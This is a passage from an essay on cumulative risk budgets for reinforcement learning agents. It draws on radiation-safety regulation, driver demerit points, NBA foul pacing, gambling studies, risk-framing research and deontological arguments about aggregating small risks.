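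On the open floor, where the task is easy, the agent with only a limit incurs five times the cost for 8 per cent more reward. On the cluttered floor, where the task is hard, every shortcut is worth more than the price of 0.1 per step, so the price doesn't restrain the agent and only the limit keeps its cost at 25.

A lasting penalty on harm also helps with two problems that arise when an agent has a hard budget or a chance constraint. If the agent has unused budget at the end of an episode, a hazard step still incurs a penalty of 0.1. An agent that has already exceeded its budget still has a reason to avoid further harm, but only where the reward per unit of harm is below $\beta$.

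### Who sets the exchange rate

One objection to a penalty for harm is that someone must decide how much reward offsets a given amount of it. Ray and colleagues favoured constraints because nobody can reliably decide this in advance.

But an agent with only a limit also trades safety for reward at some rate. On the three floors above, it accepts one more hazard step for 0.5, 0.05 or 0.01 of reward, rates that nobody chose. The trailer-yard planner whose collision rate matched its 1 per cent bound had nine more collisions in 1,000 runs than the most cautious planner, and saved 0.16 units of navigation cost per run. It therefore saved about 18 units for each extra collision, which is less than the navigation cost of a single trip. The comparison is rough, because the cautious planner collided only once and used different predictions. Still, few operators would agree to that rate if they saw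 it.

The limit also makes errors in the penalty $\beta$ less dangerous. If $\beta$ is too low, the agent's average cost is still no higher than that of an agent with only the limit. If $\beta$ is too high, the agent loses reward or stops working, which the designer can notice and correct. Ray and colleagues' worry about unsafe agents applies to a penalty used without a limit.

A designer might try to avoid setting an exchange rate between harm and reward by telling the agent to reduce harm as far as it can while keeping 90 per cent of the reward it could earn within the limit. The agent would then take about five hazard steps on the open floor and 22.5 on the cluttered floor. This rule still sets an exchange rate indirectly, and the agent gives up more reward when the task offers more.

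Part of the objection still holds. HSE acknowledges that weighing costs against benefits leaves out other ethical considerations, and that some people think certain hazards are wrong whatever the benefits. It bases its upper limit instead on the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. For the same reason, a designer shouldn't let an agent exceed $d$, however high the reward.

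Regulators have also had trouble with the exchange rate, mostly because the law is vague about it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in 2021 that ALARA requires reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. In its 2026 proposal to drop the principle, the agency complains that American operators differ widely in how much they spend to avoid a given dose, generally spend well above its benchmark, and often continue "without a reasonable stopping point". If one plant spends ten times as much per unit of dose avoided as another, moving some of the money to the second would prevent more exposure for the same total spending.

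That is an argument for stating how much a reduction in risk is worth. But the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the agency rejected a mere clarification on the grounds that it would probably leave the dispute unresolved. The agency instead proposes a "graded approach", with stricter protective measures as doses increase. For an agent, this would resemble placing little value on reducing risk far below the limit and more on reducing it near the limit. The American Institute of Physics points out that the proposal keeps the assumption that harm is proportional to dose. On that assumption, avoiding a given amount of dose is worth as much far below the limit as near it. The agency answers that the risk from very low doses is too uncertain to justify large expense.

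It is unclear whether doses will rise without ALARA. The agency and the industry told McDermott that they expect doses to stay far below the limits, because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. If so, a plant's own costs give it a reason to keep doses low. Point has no such incentive, since a hazard only uses up its budget. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, notes that the average worker's dose has been well below the American limit with ALARA in place, and suggests that the country may need to adopt the lower international limit if it drops the principle. A tighter limit would also make sense for an agent that has no other reason to avoid risk.

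Higley also gives an example of a precaution that may do more harm than good. A worker who wears a respirator and full protective clothing to avoid a small dose moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress. Penalizing an agent for one kind of harm can likewise lead it to cause another kind that its cost function doesn't include.

Britain is keeping the principle but reconsidering the factor $F$. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) reports that in 2011 a judge in the country's highest court called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the law. A government taskforce on nuclear regulation agreed in November 2025 and recommended asking only what is proportionate, which would bring $F$ closer to 1. Nail's law firm had proposed substantially the same test. In March 2026, the UK government promised in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) to define "grossly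 disproportionate" in legislation.

The taskforce also wanted a point at which the duty to reduce risk normally ends. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it recommended that risks at or below the broadly acceptable level should generally count as ALARP already. The government complains that the nuclear regulator's target for public exposure, 0.02 mSv a year, leads to expensive upgrades with no health benefit, when the average person in the UK receives 2.6 mSv from all sources. At a risk of 4 per cent per sievert, 0.02 mSv adds slightly less than a 1 in a million chance of fatal cancer, which is about HSE's threshold for broadly acceptable risk. An agent could have a similar floor, $b$, with the price applied only to average cost above it. The designer would then have to choose three numbers instead of one.

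### How safe an automated car has to be

Surveys about automated cars suggest that the public, too, distinguishes between a risk it will tolerate and one it is content with. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either human drivers or automated cars. Automated cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for the risk to be tolerable. Half the respondents wanted the risk to be about 100 times lower than the current traffic risk for it to be broadly acceptable. A manufacturer that stopped improving its cars once they were five times as safe as human drivers would be treating the tolerable risk as a budget.

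Answers like these don't settle what the limit should be. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) traced part of the demand for extreme safety to drivers' belief that they are better than average. People who believe this expect little benefit from a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver, even if most of them are wrong about their own driving.

A strict requirement can also lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND compared different dates for introducing automated cars. In most of their scenarios, allowing the cars when they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. This is the strongest case for using an allowance, because leaving the risk unused leads to the same kind of harm that the allowance is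 meant to limit. But it is no reason to stop making the cars safer once they are on the road.

Some planning software for these cars already limits risk while also trying to reduce risk below the limit. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp (2023) built a planner that estimates the risk each possible path poses to everyone on the road. One of its five principles is a maximum acceptable risk. The others include reducing the total risk and giving priority to whoever is worst off, so the planner chooses the safer of two otherwise similar paths even when both are below the maximum.

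## How people spend and judge risk under a budget

Millions of people already live under a cumulative budget. In many countries, drivers get penalty points for each traffic offence and lose their licence for a time if they reach a set total. Points expire after a few years. The points a driver can still collect without losing their licence are slack, and the driver decides which offences to spend them on.

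Drivers may use that slack in ways they would not approve of. Someone who speeds because they have no points on their licence yet may still want the police to stop everyone else who speeds.

### Drivers close to losing a licence

Suppose speeding on one trip is worth $g$ to a driver, the chance of a conviction is $q$, and the fine is $f$. If $W(p)$ is the value of a licence with $p$ points on it, and each conviction adds one point, speeding is worthwhile when

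$$g>q\,\bigl[f+W(p)-W(p+1)\bigr].$$

The difference $W(p)-W(p+1)$ is the shadow price of a point. *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues, 2011) shows that if points never expire, it rises as the driver gets closer to the limit. A conviction hardly changes the chance of ever losing the licence for a driver with no points, but it takes the licence away from a driver one point below the limit. Drivers should therefore become more careful as they approach the limit. An agent with an expected-cost limit would not, because its shadow price is constant.

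This is hard to test, because the drivers with the most points are mostly people who like to speed. Pinquet and colleagues followed about 40,000 licence holders in Quebec, where the limit was 12 points until 1990 and 15 afterwards. The risk of a new offence rose with the number of points up to seven, where drivers were 2.65 times as likely to offend as similar drivers with none. Above seven it stopped rising, and drivers with nine points had a risk about 19 per cent lower than those with seven. Differences in character alone would make the risk keep rising, so the fall suggests that drivers changed their behaviour. However, few drivers had that many points. The authorities also send a warning letter at about seven points, so some drivers may simply have learned their total from it.

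Pinquet and colleagues also estimated the shadow price in money. For drivers with more than seven points, the added risk of losing their licence from one more offence was as unwelcome as losing $120 to $195, assuming that drivers discount the future at 3 per cent a year, or $41 to $56 at 6 per cent. The average fine was $130.

In Quebec, demerit points expire two years after a conviction. Chandler (2012), in *Assessing the Impact of Deterrence on Road Safety*, used records of almost 3 million Quebec drivers to compare drivers who had the same number of points, some of whom were about to have three points expire. Among drivers with ten points, 12.2 per cent of those whose points expired committed an offence in the next two months, compared with 8.1 per cent of the others. Among drivers with 14 points, the figures were 10.7 and 5.9 per cent. Below nine points, having points expire didn't make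 drivers offend more.

The estimate for 14 points may be too high. Chandler compared offences from 2010 but left out everyone who lost a licence between 2006 and 2010. Drivers who still had 14 points and then offended would normally lose their licence. Those who lost it before the end of the year dropped out of the data, so the remaining drivers looked more careful than the whole group was. A driver with ten points rarely loses their licence for a single offence, so that estimate is more reliable.

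Drivers also became less careful in the two months before their points expired, even though a new offence could still put them over the limit. They may have known that Quebec adds points on the date of conviction, not the date of the offence. When an offence put a driver's licence at risk, the conviction came three to four months later than usual, which gave old points time to expire. These drivers got more out of their budget by delaying when new points counted against it.

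Studies in other countries also find that drivers are more cautious near the limit. Norwegian drivers lose their licence for six months if they get eight points within three years, and most offences cost two or three. *Effects of a penalty point system on traffic violations* (2017) found that drivers with four points went on to collect the most new points, and that those closer to the limit collected fewer. *How Effective Are Non‐Monetary Instruments for Safe Driving?* (Abay, 2018) found that after Denmark introduced points, drivers with at least one point cut their offences by 9 to 34 per cent, and those with more points cut them further.

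The caution doesn't always last. *Long-term effects of alternative deterrence policies* (Abay and Kahsay, 2018) found that the effect of Danish points faded after two years, while that of a conditional suspension persisted. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV cites a worldwide analysis in which the benefits of points systems seemed to wear off in less than 18 months, probably because drivers had little chance of being caught.

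### Where drivers spend their points

An agent that maximises reward spends its budget where each unit brings the most reward. Benedettini and Nicita (2011), in *The Costs of Avoiding Accidents*, argue that Italian drivers do the same with their licence points. Drivers lost five points for not wearing a seat belt, and five for breaking the speed limit by 10 to 40 km/h. Wearing a belt therefore left a driver with five more points to use on speeding, which gets people to their destination sooner. After Italy introduced the points system, seat-belt offences fell by 68 per cent, while other offences fell only slightly or not at all.

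At the same time, Italy sharply raised the fine for not wearing a seat belt, and wearing one takes almost no effort. Drivers could have started wearing belts for those reasons, not to save points for other offences. The Danish results also count against a single budget. Abay and Kahsay found that drivers mainly cut back on the type of offence they had been punished for, whereas drivers who treated all points alike would give up whichever offences they valued least.

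The Italian study also found that each 1 per cent fall in seat-belt offences went with 0.13 per cent fewer deaths and injuries among people in cars and 0.18 per cent more among people outside them. Benedettini and Nicita attribute this to belted drivers feeling safer and driving more dangerously. Total accidents still fell by 10 per cent, but a pedestrian would have reason to object to belted drivers taking more risks.

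A points system counts convictions, which are only a rough measure of danger. In Quebec, drivers' risk of an accident kept rising until they had ten points, although their risk of an offence peaked at seven. Pinquet and colleagues suggest that some drivers near the limit may have watched out for radar without otherwise driving more safely. Their records also included accidents that weren't the driver's fault, which would partly hide any improvement.

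Drivers seem to respond less to the finer details of the rules. From December 1992, Quebec also charged drivers an insurance premium that rose in steps with their points and started again from zero every two years. Just before a premium was due, one more offence raised the expected charge by $47.65 for a driver with two points, but by only $3.43 for a driver with four. A driver trying to minimise these charges would therefore be more careful with two points than with four. Offences fell by about 15 per cent after the reform, but Pinquet and colleagues found no significant evidence that the strength of drivers' response depended on their points. They think drivers may not have known the rules well enough. A reinforcement learning agent that could observe its points would have thousands of episodes to learn how the premium rises.

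### Coaches who save fouls

In the National Basketball Association (NBA), players who commit six personal fouls must leave the game for good. These fouls are a hard budget, and coaches pace its use by benching players who have used too much of it. Under the usual rule, known as "Q+1", a starter sits out when he has one more foul than the number of the current quarter, which means two fouls in the first quarter or three in the second. The allowance grows by one foul each quarter.

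Walco (2018), in *Are NBA Coaches Too Conservative with Players in Foul Trouble?*, found coaches following the rule across all 1,230 games of a regular season. Starters with three fouls were on the court 8.6 per cent of the time in the last minute of the first half and 98.7 per cent of the time in the first minute of the second half. They had the same number of fouls left in both minutes, but after half-time three fouls no longer exceeded the coaches' allowance for that point in the game.

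Researchers disagree about whether this caution helps teams win. Maymin, Maymin and Shen (2012), in *Strategically Idling Resources in the NBA*, calculated how a starter's fouls affect the probability of winning, and recommended Q+1 when the starter is likely to be valuable later or the replacement is good. According to Pelton (2011), in *Rethinking Foul Trouble*, the analysis used the 2006–07 season and accounted for the score, the time left and the strength of the teams. Abbott (2011), in *Research*, reports another reason to bench starters in foul trouble, which is that they play worse.

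Walco reached the opposite conclusion, that benching starters in foul trouble loses more playing time than leaving them on the court. For every minute that starters spent in foul trouble, they lost about 16 seconds of playing time over the game. Walco's simulation suggests that if coaches had left them in, more of them would have fouled out, but they would have lost only about 5 seconds per minute.

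Walco also found that teams did better with a player in foul trouble on the court, partly because referees called fewer fouls on them. But most of these players scored less efficiently, and the team's advantage appeared only after adjusting for factors such as the score and the stage of the game. Coaches also choose which players in foul trouble to keep on the court, and the ones they bench might do worse if they played.

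Part of the dispute is whether the end of a game matters more than earlier play. A basket in the last minute changes the probability of winning more than one in the first quarter, but both add two points to the final score. Walco imagines a team that gains 10 points in each quarter its star plays and loses 20 in the quarter he sits out. It wins by 10 whether he misses the third quarter or the fourth. Saving the star could still help if the coach can wait to see whether the game is close and then play him longer than planned. But in Walco's data, benched starters didn't get all their lost minutes back. If benching them is a mistake, it is a small one, since Walco estimates that it loses a team about 0.6 wins in an 82-game season.

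Many fans approve of the coaches' caution, even when it works against the coach's goal. Walco asked 400 fans about a star who gets his third foul five minutes before half-time. When the coach's only goal was to win, about half would have benched him, and most of those wanted to save him for later. Walco told the other 202 fans that the coach's only goal was to give the player as much playing time as possible, and 92 of them still chose to bench him. Benching makes no sense for that goal, because the player is certain to lose minutes now, while he might not lose any later if he stayed in.

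So people can favour saving a budget even when saving leaves them with less of what the budget is for. Walco suggests that they overestimate the chance that the player will foul out. *Sudden-death aversion* (2018) describes a more general tendency to avoid strategies that could fail immediately, even when they have the best overall chance of success. If people prefer an automated agent to save its allowance, the same fear of running out might explain it.

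### Gambling after a win or a loss

Near a limit, drivers and coaches become more careful. Gamblers sometimes do the reverse. In 1990 the economist Richard Thaler and the decision researcher Eric Johnson published experiments on how earlier wins and losses change people's willingness to take risks. In one set of choices, business students played for real money:

| What has just happened | The gamble | The alternative | Took the gamble |
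|---|---|---|---|
| Won $30 | even chance of winning or losing $9 | no change | 70% |
| Lost $30 | even chance of winning or losing $9 | no change | 40% |
| Lost $30 | one-in-three chance of winning $30 | a certain $10 | 60% |

Thaler and Johnson called the first result the house-money effect, after gamblers who treat their winnings as the casino's money and bet them freely. The students were more cautious after a loss, unless a gamble could win back everything they had lost, an exception known as the break-even effect.

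The agent with a CVaR limit in the earlier example also took a risky shortcut after bad luck, but it did so because the shortcut had a lower expected cost than the detour, not to recover its losses.

Other studies disagreed about whether people take more or less risk after losing. In 2016 the economist Alex Imas proposed that the answer depends on whether the loss is settled. Participants received $8 and could bet up to $2 in each of four rounds, with a one-in-six chance of getting back seven times their stake. After three rounds, some had to hand over the money they had lost, while the rest would settle at the end. Those who had paid bet less in the last round, while those who had not yet settled their losses bet more.

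Together, these studies suggest that people become careful when they know they are near a limit and the next mistake would lose them something large. They seem to take more risks when they feel they have a surplus to risk, or when a gamble could undo a loss they haven't yet accepted as final.

A budget for harm fits only part of this pattern. A worker who reaches December with most of the year's allowance unused might treat it like house money. But no gamble can win back used budget, because the harm counted against it is never negative. People can, however, try to win back lost reward. A delivery driver who is running late can make up time by speeding, and may take risks that wouldn't have seemed worthwhile on schedule.

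If Imas's result carries over from money to safety, a team that treats each delay as final when it happens might take fewer risks than one that has to make up the total by the end of the month. This is a guess, since the participants were betting a few dollars of their own and nobody else could be hurt.

### One trip or a lifetime of trips

When people are asked to approve a risk, the answer can depend on the period it covers. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978, when most American motorists didn't wear seat belts. The chance of dying on a single car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, and the chance of a disabling injury was about 1 in 100,000. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of death comes to

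$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{3{,}500{,}000}\right)^{40{,}000}\approx 0.011,$$

or about 1 per cent. The chance of at least one disabling injury is about 33 per cent.

Slovic and colleagues gave some people the figures for one trip and others the figures for a lifetime. In the first group, 10 per cent expected to wear a belt more often as a result, compared with 39 per cent in the second. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54 per cent in the first group and 78 per cent in the second. These were stated intentions and opinions, and people may behave differently in the car.

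The two descriptions are equivalent, so anyone who could work out one from the other should give the same answer to both. Most people can't reliably make that conversion. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let people bet either on an even chance of drawing a red marble or on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag with 10 per cent red marbles, with the marble put back after each draw. Most people preferred the even chance, although the seven tries succeed 52 per cent of the time. They seem to have kept their estimate for the seven tries too close to the 10 per cent chance of a single draw.

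People err in both directions when they judge cumulative risk. In 2019 Cristóbal De La Maza and colleagues asked people to judge the chance of at least one flood over many years. One group severely underestimated it, and another moderately overestimated it. Those who underestimated it also made riskier choices about insurance. Telling people the cumulative figure improved both their judgements and their choices, so at least some of the disagreement came from faulty arithmetic.

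### What an approval covers

A company might seek public approval for a delivery robot that has a 1 in a million chance of seriously injuring someone on each delivery. If the robot makes 60,000 deliveries a year, the chance of at least one serious injury is about 6 per cent in a year and 45 per cent in ten years. All of these figures are accurate, so the company can truthfully quote the risk per delivery while its opponents quote the risk over ten years.

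If people approve the risk of one delivery, that is weak evidence that they accept the ten-year risk, unless they know how many deliveries there will be and what the total risk is. Many would underestimate the total, so the company can't assume that they have accepted it. A designer who sets a per-step limit by asking people what risk is acceptable at each step has the same problem.

Asking people about the total risk spares them from adding up small risks, but it can bias their answers in other ways. A 1 per cent lifetime risk of death sounds alarming without the 40,000 useful trips that come with it, so people who see the risk for a lifetime should also see the benefits for a lifetime. Approving a total also doesn't mean approving its timing. People who accept a 6 per cent risk over a year may not expect the robot to take most of that risk during one week outside a school.

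A designer can put more weight on approval that people give under both descriptions of the risk. In the seat-belt study, a majority of both groups supported the law, so changing the period affected only the size of the majority. If support had been 40 per cent in one group and 60 per cent in the other, neither result would have settled much. It would then help to show people both risk figures together, along with the benefits, and ask again.

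Surveys about automated cars have mostly asked how safe the cars must be overall. Designers can't learn from the answers whether passengers and pedestrians would mind if the software saved its risk budget for the end of a journey.

### Asking people about an automated agent

Walco's survey comes closer, because it asked fans whether to save a budget or keep spending it. But it was about a human coach, and if the budget had run out, the team would have lost a player and nobody would have been injured. An experimenter could find out what people think of an automated agent's timing by describing a robot that carries supplies through a hospital. The robot makes 100 trips in a shift, and its total chance of knocking somebody over on those trips must stay within 1 per cent.

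Participants would compare three schedules. In the early schedule, each of the first ten trips has a 0.1 per cent risk of an accident and the rest have none. In the late schedule, the last ten trips carry the risk instead. In the even schedule, every trip has a 0.01 per cent risk. The chance of at least one accident is almost exactly 1 per cent under all three, and the robot delivers the same supplies. If it hits someone, a replacement finishes the shift, so an early accident doesn't reduce deliveries.

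Each participant would rate how acceptable each schedule is and then choose one, before learning whether anyone was hurt. Otherwise, a lucky shift could make a bad schedule look reasonable. The experimenter would vary two things at random:

- **The description of the risk.** Some participants see only the risk of each trip, some see only the total, and some see both on a chart.
- **The people exposed.** In one version, the same staff are in the corridors all day. In the other, morning visitors leave before the evening visitors arrive.

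If people preferred the late schedule only when they couldn't see that the totals were equal, the preference would probably come from a mistake like the one Walco's fans made. If they still preferred the even schedule with the chart in front of them, a designer would have better reason to think they care about timing itself. A stronger preference for the even schedule when the visitors change would suggest they care about fairness between the two groups.

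About 390 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference between 50 and 60 per cent approval four times out of five. Some participants should also judge a human porter with the same three schedules, to show whether people hold the robot to a different standard.

All three schedules deliver the same supplies, so a participant's choice between them wouldn't show how strong the preference is. The experimenter could also ask how many of the 100 deliveries participants would give up to get the schedule they prefer. Someone who would give up 20 cares a good deal about when the robot takes its risks, while someone who wouldn't give up even one may be content to let the robot decide.

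## Whether a series of acceptable risks is itself acceptable

Knowing exactly how small risks add up doesn't settle whether it is permissible to take all of them when it is permissible to take each one. The question is hardest for deontological theories of ethics, which hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would prevent something worse. Absolutist versions allow no exceptions. Huemer points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) that if any chance of wronging somebody made an act wrong, nearly everything would be wrong, because hardly anyone can be certain that an act won't wrong somebody. But the prohibition would almost never apply if it covered only acts that were certain to wrong somebody. The obvious compromise is a threshold below which a good enough reason can justify the risk and above which no reason can.

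Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that thresholds lead to a contradiction. In their example, two skiers are heading down a mountain by different paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A shooter can save each group only by killing the skier above it. The shooter's moral theory allows killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing someone who is a danger by accident, and the shooter can't tell which kind of person either skier is. If the threshold is 10 per cent and each skier independently has a 9 per cent chance of being innocent, the argument runs as follows:

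1. The shooter may kill a skier whose chance of being innocent is below 10 per cent.
2. The shooter may therefore kill the first skier whether or not they kill the second, and the second whether or not they kill the first.
3. If someone may do one thing whether or not they do another, and the other whether or not they do the first, they may do both.
4. So the shooter may kill both skiers.
5. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is $1-0.91^2$, or 17.2 per cent, which is above the threshold. So the shooter may not kill both.

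Huemer calls step 3 "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". The words "whether or not" exclude cases where one act changes the effect of the other. For example, if cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off, it is fine to cut either wire but not both. In the skier case, neither act changes the effect of the other. With 50 skiers, the chance of killing at least one innocent person would be 99 per cent.

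Any particular threshold also needs a defence, since it seems arbitrary to allow a risk of 9.9 per cent and forbid one of 10.1. *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (Tarsney 2018) derives a threshold from a weak principle that rules out an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of moral worth and more likely to reach some. In one example, someone has a ticket to a game but may have promised to spend the afternoon painting a friend's house. An absolutist ranks keeping a promise above any game and breaking one below any dull afternoon. The principle then requires painting if the chance of a promise is at least 50 per cent. Tarsney admits that this threshold is much too lax for a judge who might punish an innocent person, and treats it as a minimum that stricter rules could add to. The threshold also leaves the contradiction in place, because two independent risks of 49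 per cent are each allowed but make a combined risk of 74 per cent.

### From one risk to ten named victims

Tarsney extends the problem into a chain of eight steps. Each act in the chain has an independent 1 per cent chance of killing an innocent person and is certain to save ten others.

1. One person may do this once.
2. A thousand unconnected people may each do it once.
3. One person may do it a thousand times over a lifetime, on separate occasions.
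4. That person may do it a thousand times at the same moment, by pressing a thousand buttons.
5. They may press a master button instead, which has the same effect as all the others.
6. They may press the master button even if there are no separate buttons.
7. They may press it even if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die.
8. They may press it even if they know the names of those ten.

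At step 2, the chance that an innocent person dies is about 99.996 per cent. At step 8, one person knowingly kills ten people to save 10,000, which no absolutist can accept. An absolutist who accepts the first step therefore has to reject a later one, even though each step seems to differ from the previous one only in a minor detail.

### Judging each act on its own

Tarsney replies that morality applies to single choices. An absolutist must not lie now even to avoid telling five equally bad lies later, which suggests that absolutism doesn't add up a person's wrongs over time. On this view, a series has no overall chance of wrongdoing to compare with a threshold, and the shooter is permitted to kill both skiers.

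The reply faces a problem if the shooter can hit both skiers with a single bullet. If that is one act, it is forbidden because its risk is 17.2 per cent, even though killing both with two bullets would be permissible. Tarsney answers that the shooter still makes two choices, because they control each skier's fate separately. But if the only possible shot would hit both, there is only one choice, and the shot is forbidden. The shooter may therefore kill both with one bullet only if it was also possible to kill them one at a time. Tarsney calls this result, which amounts to rejecting step 6, extremely counterintuitive but thinks every alternative is worse.

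An example in *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (Tenenbaum 2017) makes it harder to believe that splitting a risky act into smaller ones can make it acceptable. It is wrong to fire a revolver at Mary with bullets in four of its six chambers, which has a 67 per cent chance of shooting her. Firing six such revolvers with one bullet in each is no better, and the chance is almost the same. Tenenbaum then imagines 220 guns, each with one bullet in 200 chambers. Firing them all still has a 67 per cent chance of shooting her, although each trigger pull has only a 0.5 per cent chance of firing a bullet. A risk limit of 1 per cent for each pull would therefore permit all 220.

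Tenenbaum concludes that a series of acts can be wrong even if each act is permissible, because adopting a policy is itself an act. Suppose an office worker brings a dog to work, knowing that one unidentified colleague is allergic. The colleague would be harmed only if a lift broke down with the dog and the colleague inside, so the risk is small enough to accept. Then the worker becomes the lift operator and rides up and down with the dog all day. Each ride is as safe as before, but the worker should now leave the dog at home.

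This seems right about the dog, but it leaves open which acts belong together. Tenenbaum holds that setting up a system of criminal courts differs in kind from a single act with the same total risk, but that firing many guns at Mary does not. Total risk can't explain this difference, because it may be the same in both cases.

Tenenbaum also considers replacing the probability threshold with knowledge, so that soldiers may kill only people they know to be attackers. This rule involves no probabilities to add up, but after enough shots, a soldier who knew each time that the target was an attacker may no longer know that all of them were, in which case a milder form of the original problem returns.

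### Judging the whole course of action

Patrick Hawley's reply to Jackson and Smith, as Huemer reconstructs it, is to apply the threshold to the entire sequence. If the shooter has killed one skier at a risk of 9 per cent, the next risk, $q$, must satisfy

$$0.09+0.91\,q\le 0.10,$$

which allows about 1.1 per cent. The shooter may therefore save one group but has to let the other ten people die. This removes any advantage from splitting, because 220 small risks to Mary count the same as one large risk.

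Huemer objects that such a rule would force a large country to stop punishing anyone, or to demand something ever closer to certainty before convicting. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is no more than 1 in 10,000, a far stricter standard than any real court uses. If every conviction carries that risk, the chance of having convicted at least one innocent person passes 10 per cent after 1,053 convictions, and a large country has many more than that.

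The rule must also specify whose acts count. If everyone's acts count, a jury has to demand stronger evidence because juries elsewhere have convicted people. If only a person's own acts count, each person has a separate lifetime allowance of risk.

### A lifetime allowance

Such an allowance is a cumulative risk budget for wronging others, and accepting it means rejecting step 3 of Tarsney's chain. In Huemer's example, one jury might need only a 95 per cent probability of guilt to convict, while another needs 99 per cent because its members had already convicted somebody who had a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Even jurors at the same trial, judging the same defendant on the same evidence, might need different standards.

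The allowance seems worst once it has run out. Suppose each emergency call an ambulance driver answers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a bystander, and the lifetime allowance is 10 per cent. After 1,053 calls the driver must refuse the next one, even if the patient will die without help. A newly hired colleague may answer the same call at the same risk. Tarsney finds it implausible that one person may take a risk and another may not, merely because the second has used up more of a "moral risk budget". The refusal makes bystanders slightly safer only if the service can't replace the driver, in which case the patient dies.

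An allowance large enough for the driver to work a full career of 20,000 calls would have to cover an 86 per cent chance of killing at least one bystander. A new driver could then take that entire risk on a single call. The driver would still need a strong reason, but would no longer be absolutely barred from taking such a large risk. A ceiling on the risk of each act would restore that bar. With the ceiling in place, the allowance would add little except the duty to refuse a patient once the allowance ran out.

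Having taken few risks in the past is also a poor reason for taking a large one today. In the dispute over American radiation limits, regulators argued that workers who had stayed below the limit could safely receive the unused part of their allowance later. That argument has some force because the same worker avoids the earlier dose and receives the later one. But a careful driver's past restraint protected other pedestrians. The pedestrian whom the driver now wants to endanger did not benefit from it, and has as much reason to object as if the driver had always been reckless.

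A cumulative risk budget also needs a rule for whether past risks still count when they caused no harm. An ambulance driver usually knows whether anyone was hit. If no one was, the chance that the driver has already killed somebody is close to zero, and counting only that chance would restore the full allowance, as with the racetrack planner that dropped the first curve from its count. Jurors rarely learn whether they convicted an innocent person, so under the same rule their allowance would keep shrinking. If the budget instead counts every past risk, a driver who has used up the allowance must let a patient die, even if no earlier trip hurt anyone.

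The same question arises when earlier choices have caused actual harm. A lecture page from Oxford's Uehiro Centre describes a runaway trolley that may kill the people on a looped track and return to the same junction, where a villain has tied up new victims. Whoever controls the lever must then choose again. Lazar (2016), in *Anton's Game*, asks how deontologists should treat sunk costs in such repeated decisions. No later choice can bring back the people already killed, so it is hard to see why their number should make the next group less worth saving.

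Past risks can still matter even if there is no risk allowance to use up. A driver with many near misses is probably dangerous, which raises the estimated risk of their next trip. And as McCarthy notes in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), someone who imposes a risk on another person sometimes has a duty to compensate them if the risk leads to harm.

### Weighing wrongs without a threshold

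Huemer would drop both the threshold and the absolutism. If certainly wronging someone gives a reason of weight $W$ against an act, a probability $p$ of wronging them gives a reason of weight $pW$. Suppose killing an innocent person is as bad as failing to save 100 people. Killing one skier then has a weight of $0.09\times100=9$ against it and ten lives in its favour. For two skiers the figures are 18 and 20, and for fifty they are 450 and 500. Both sides grow in proportion, so the verdict is the same whether the shooter judges the acts one at a time or all at once. An agent that gives every unit of expected harm the same weight is consistent in the same way.

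The drawback is that the theory now permits killing someone known to be innocent to save more than 100 others. Under it, every step of Tarsney's chain is acceptable, since ten killings count as 1,000 deaths against 10,000 people saved. Huemer considers this a reasonable position, in which only extreme circumstances can outweigh a person's rights.

The question is harder when the benefits are very small. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, observes that it is permissible to drive to a shop for popcorn despite a slight risk of killing somebody. Over enough trips, someone will die so that others can have popcorn. Yet many people believe that no number of headaches could outweigh a life. Lazar explains this belief by arguing that each sufferer would have a duty to put up with a headache to save a stranger, so none has a claim to relief if it means the stranger dies.

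Dougherty, in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, uses people's tolerance of small risks to argue against this belief. For example, a headache pill with a 1 in a billion chance of killing the person who takes it may be a good choice for each patient. If a billion people take it, it relieves a billion headaches and kills about one person. *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks* (2018) replies that Dougherty's argument depends on an ambiguity about the scope of "permissible". One such ambiguity is between "each of these acts is permissible" and "it is permissible to do them all". Step 3 of the skiers argument is meant to justify moving from the first claim to the second.

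Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that an absolutist theory contradicts itself if it uses a fixed threshold to forbid some acts that might be wrong and permit others, judges each act without regard to the alternatives, and gives equivalent acts the same verdict. The proof assumes that the moral value of one feature of an act doesn't depend on the act's other features. It also assumes that a series is equivalent to the acts that make it up, which Tenenbaum would deny.

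Lee-Stronach offers two repairs. One ranks wrongs strictly above benefits, so benefits only break ties. This is consistent but extreme, because the shooter could never kill a skier who had even a 1 in a billion chance of being innocent. The other caps how much good can count against a wrong. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach 2019) explores this approach and argues that absolutism can answer its critics with ordinary expected utility theory, in which an option's value is the probability-weighted average of its possible results.

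To see how a ceiling works, let killing an innocent person count 100 against an act, and let saving $n$ people count $80n/(n+10)$ in its favour. However many people the shooter saves, the benefit stays below 80, so nothing justifies a certain killing. Uncertain ones may still be permissible:

| Skiers killed | Expected wrong | Value of lives saved | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 40 | 31 |
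| 2 | 18 | 53.3 | 35.3 |
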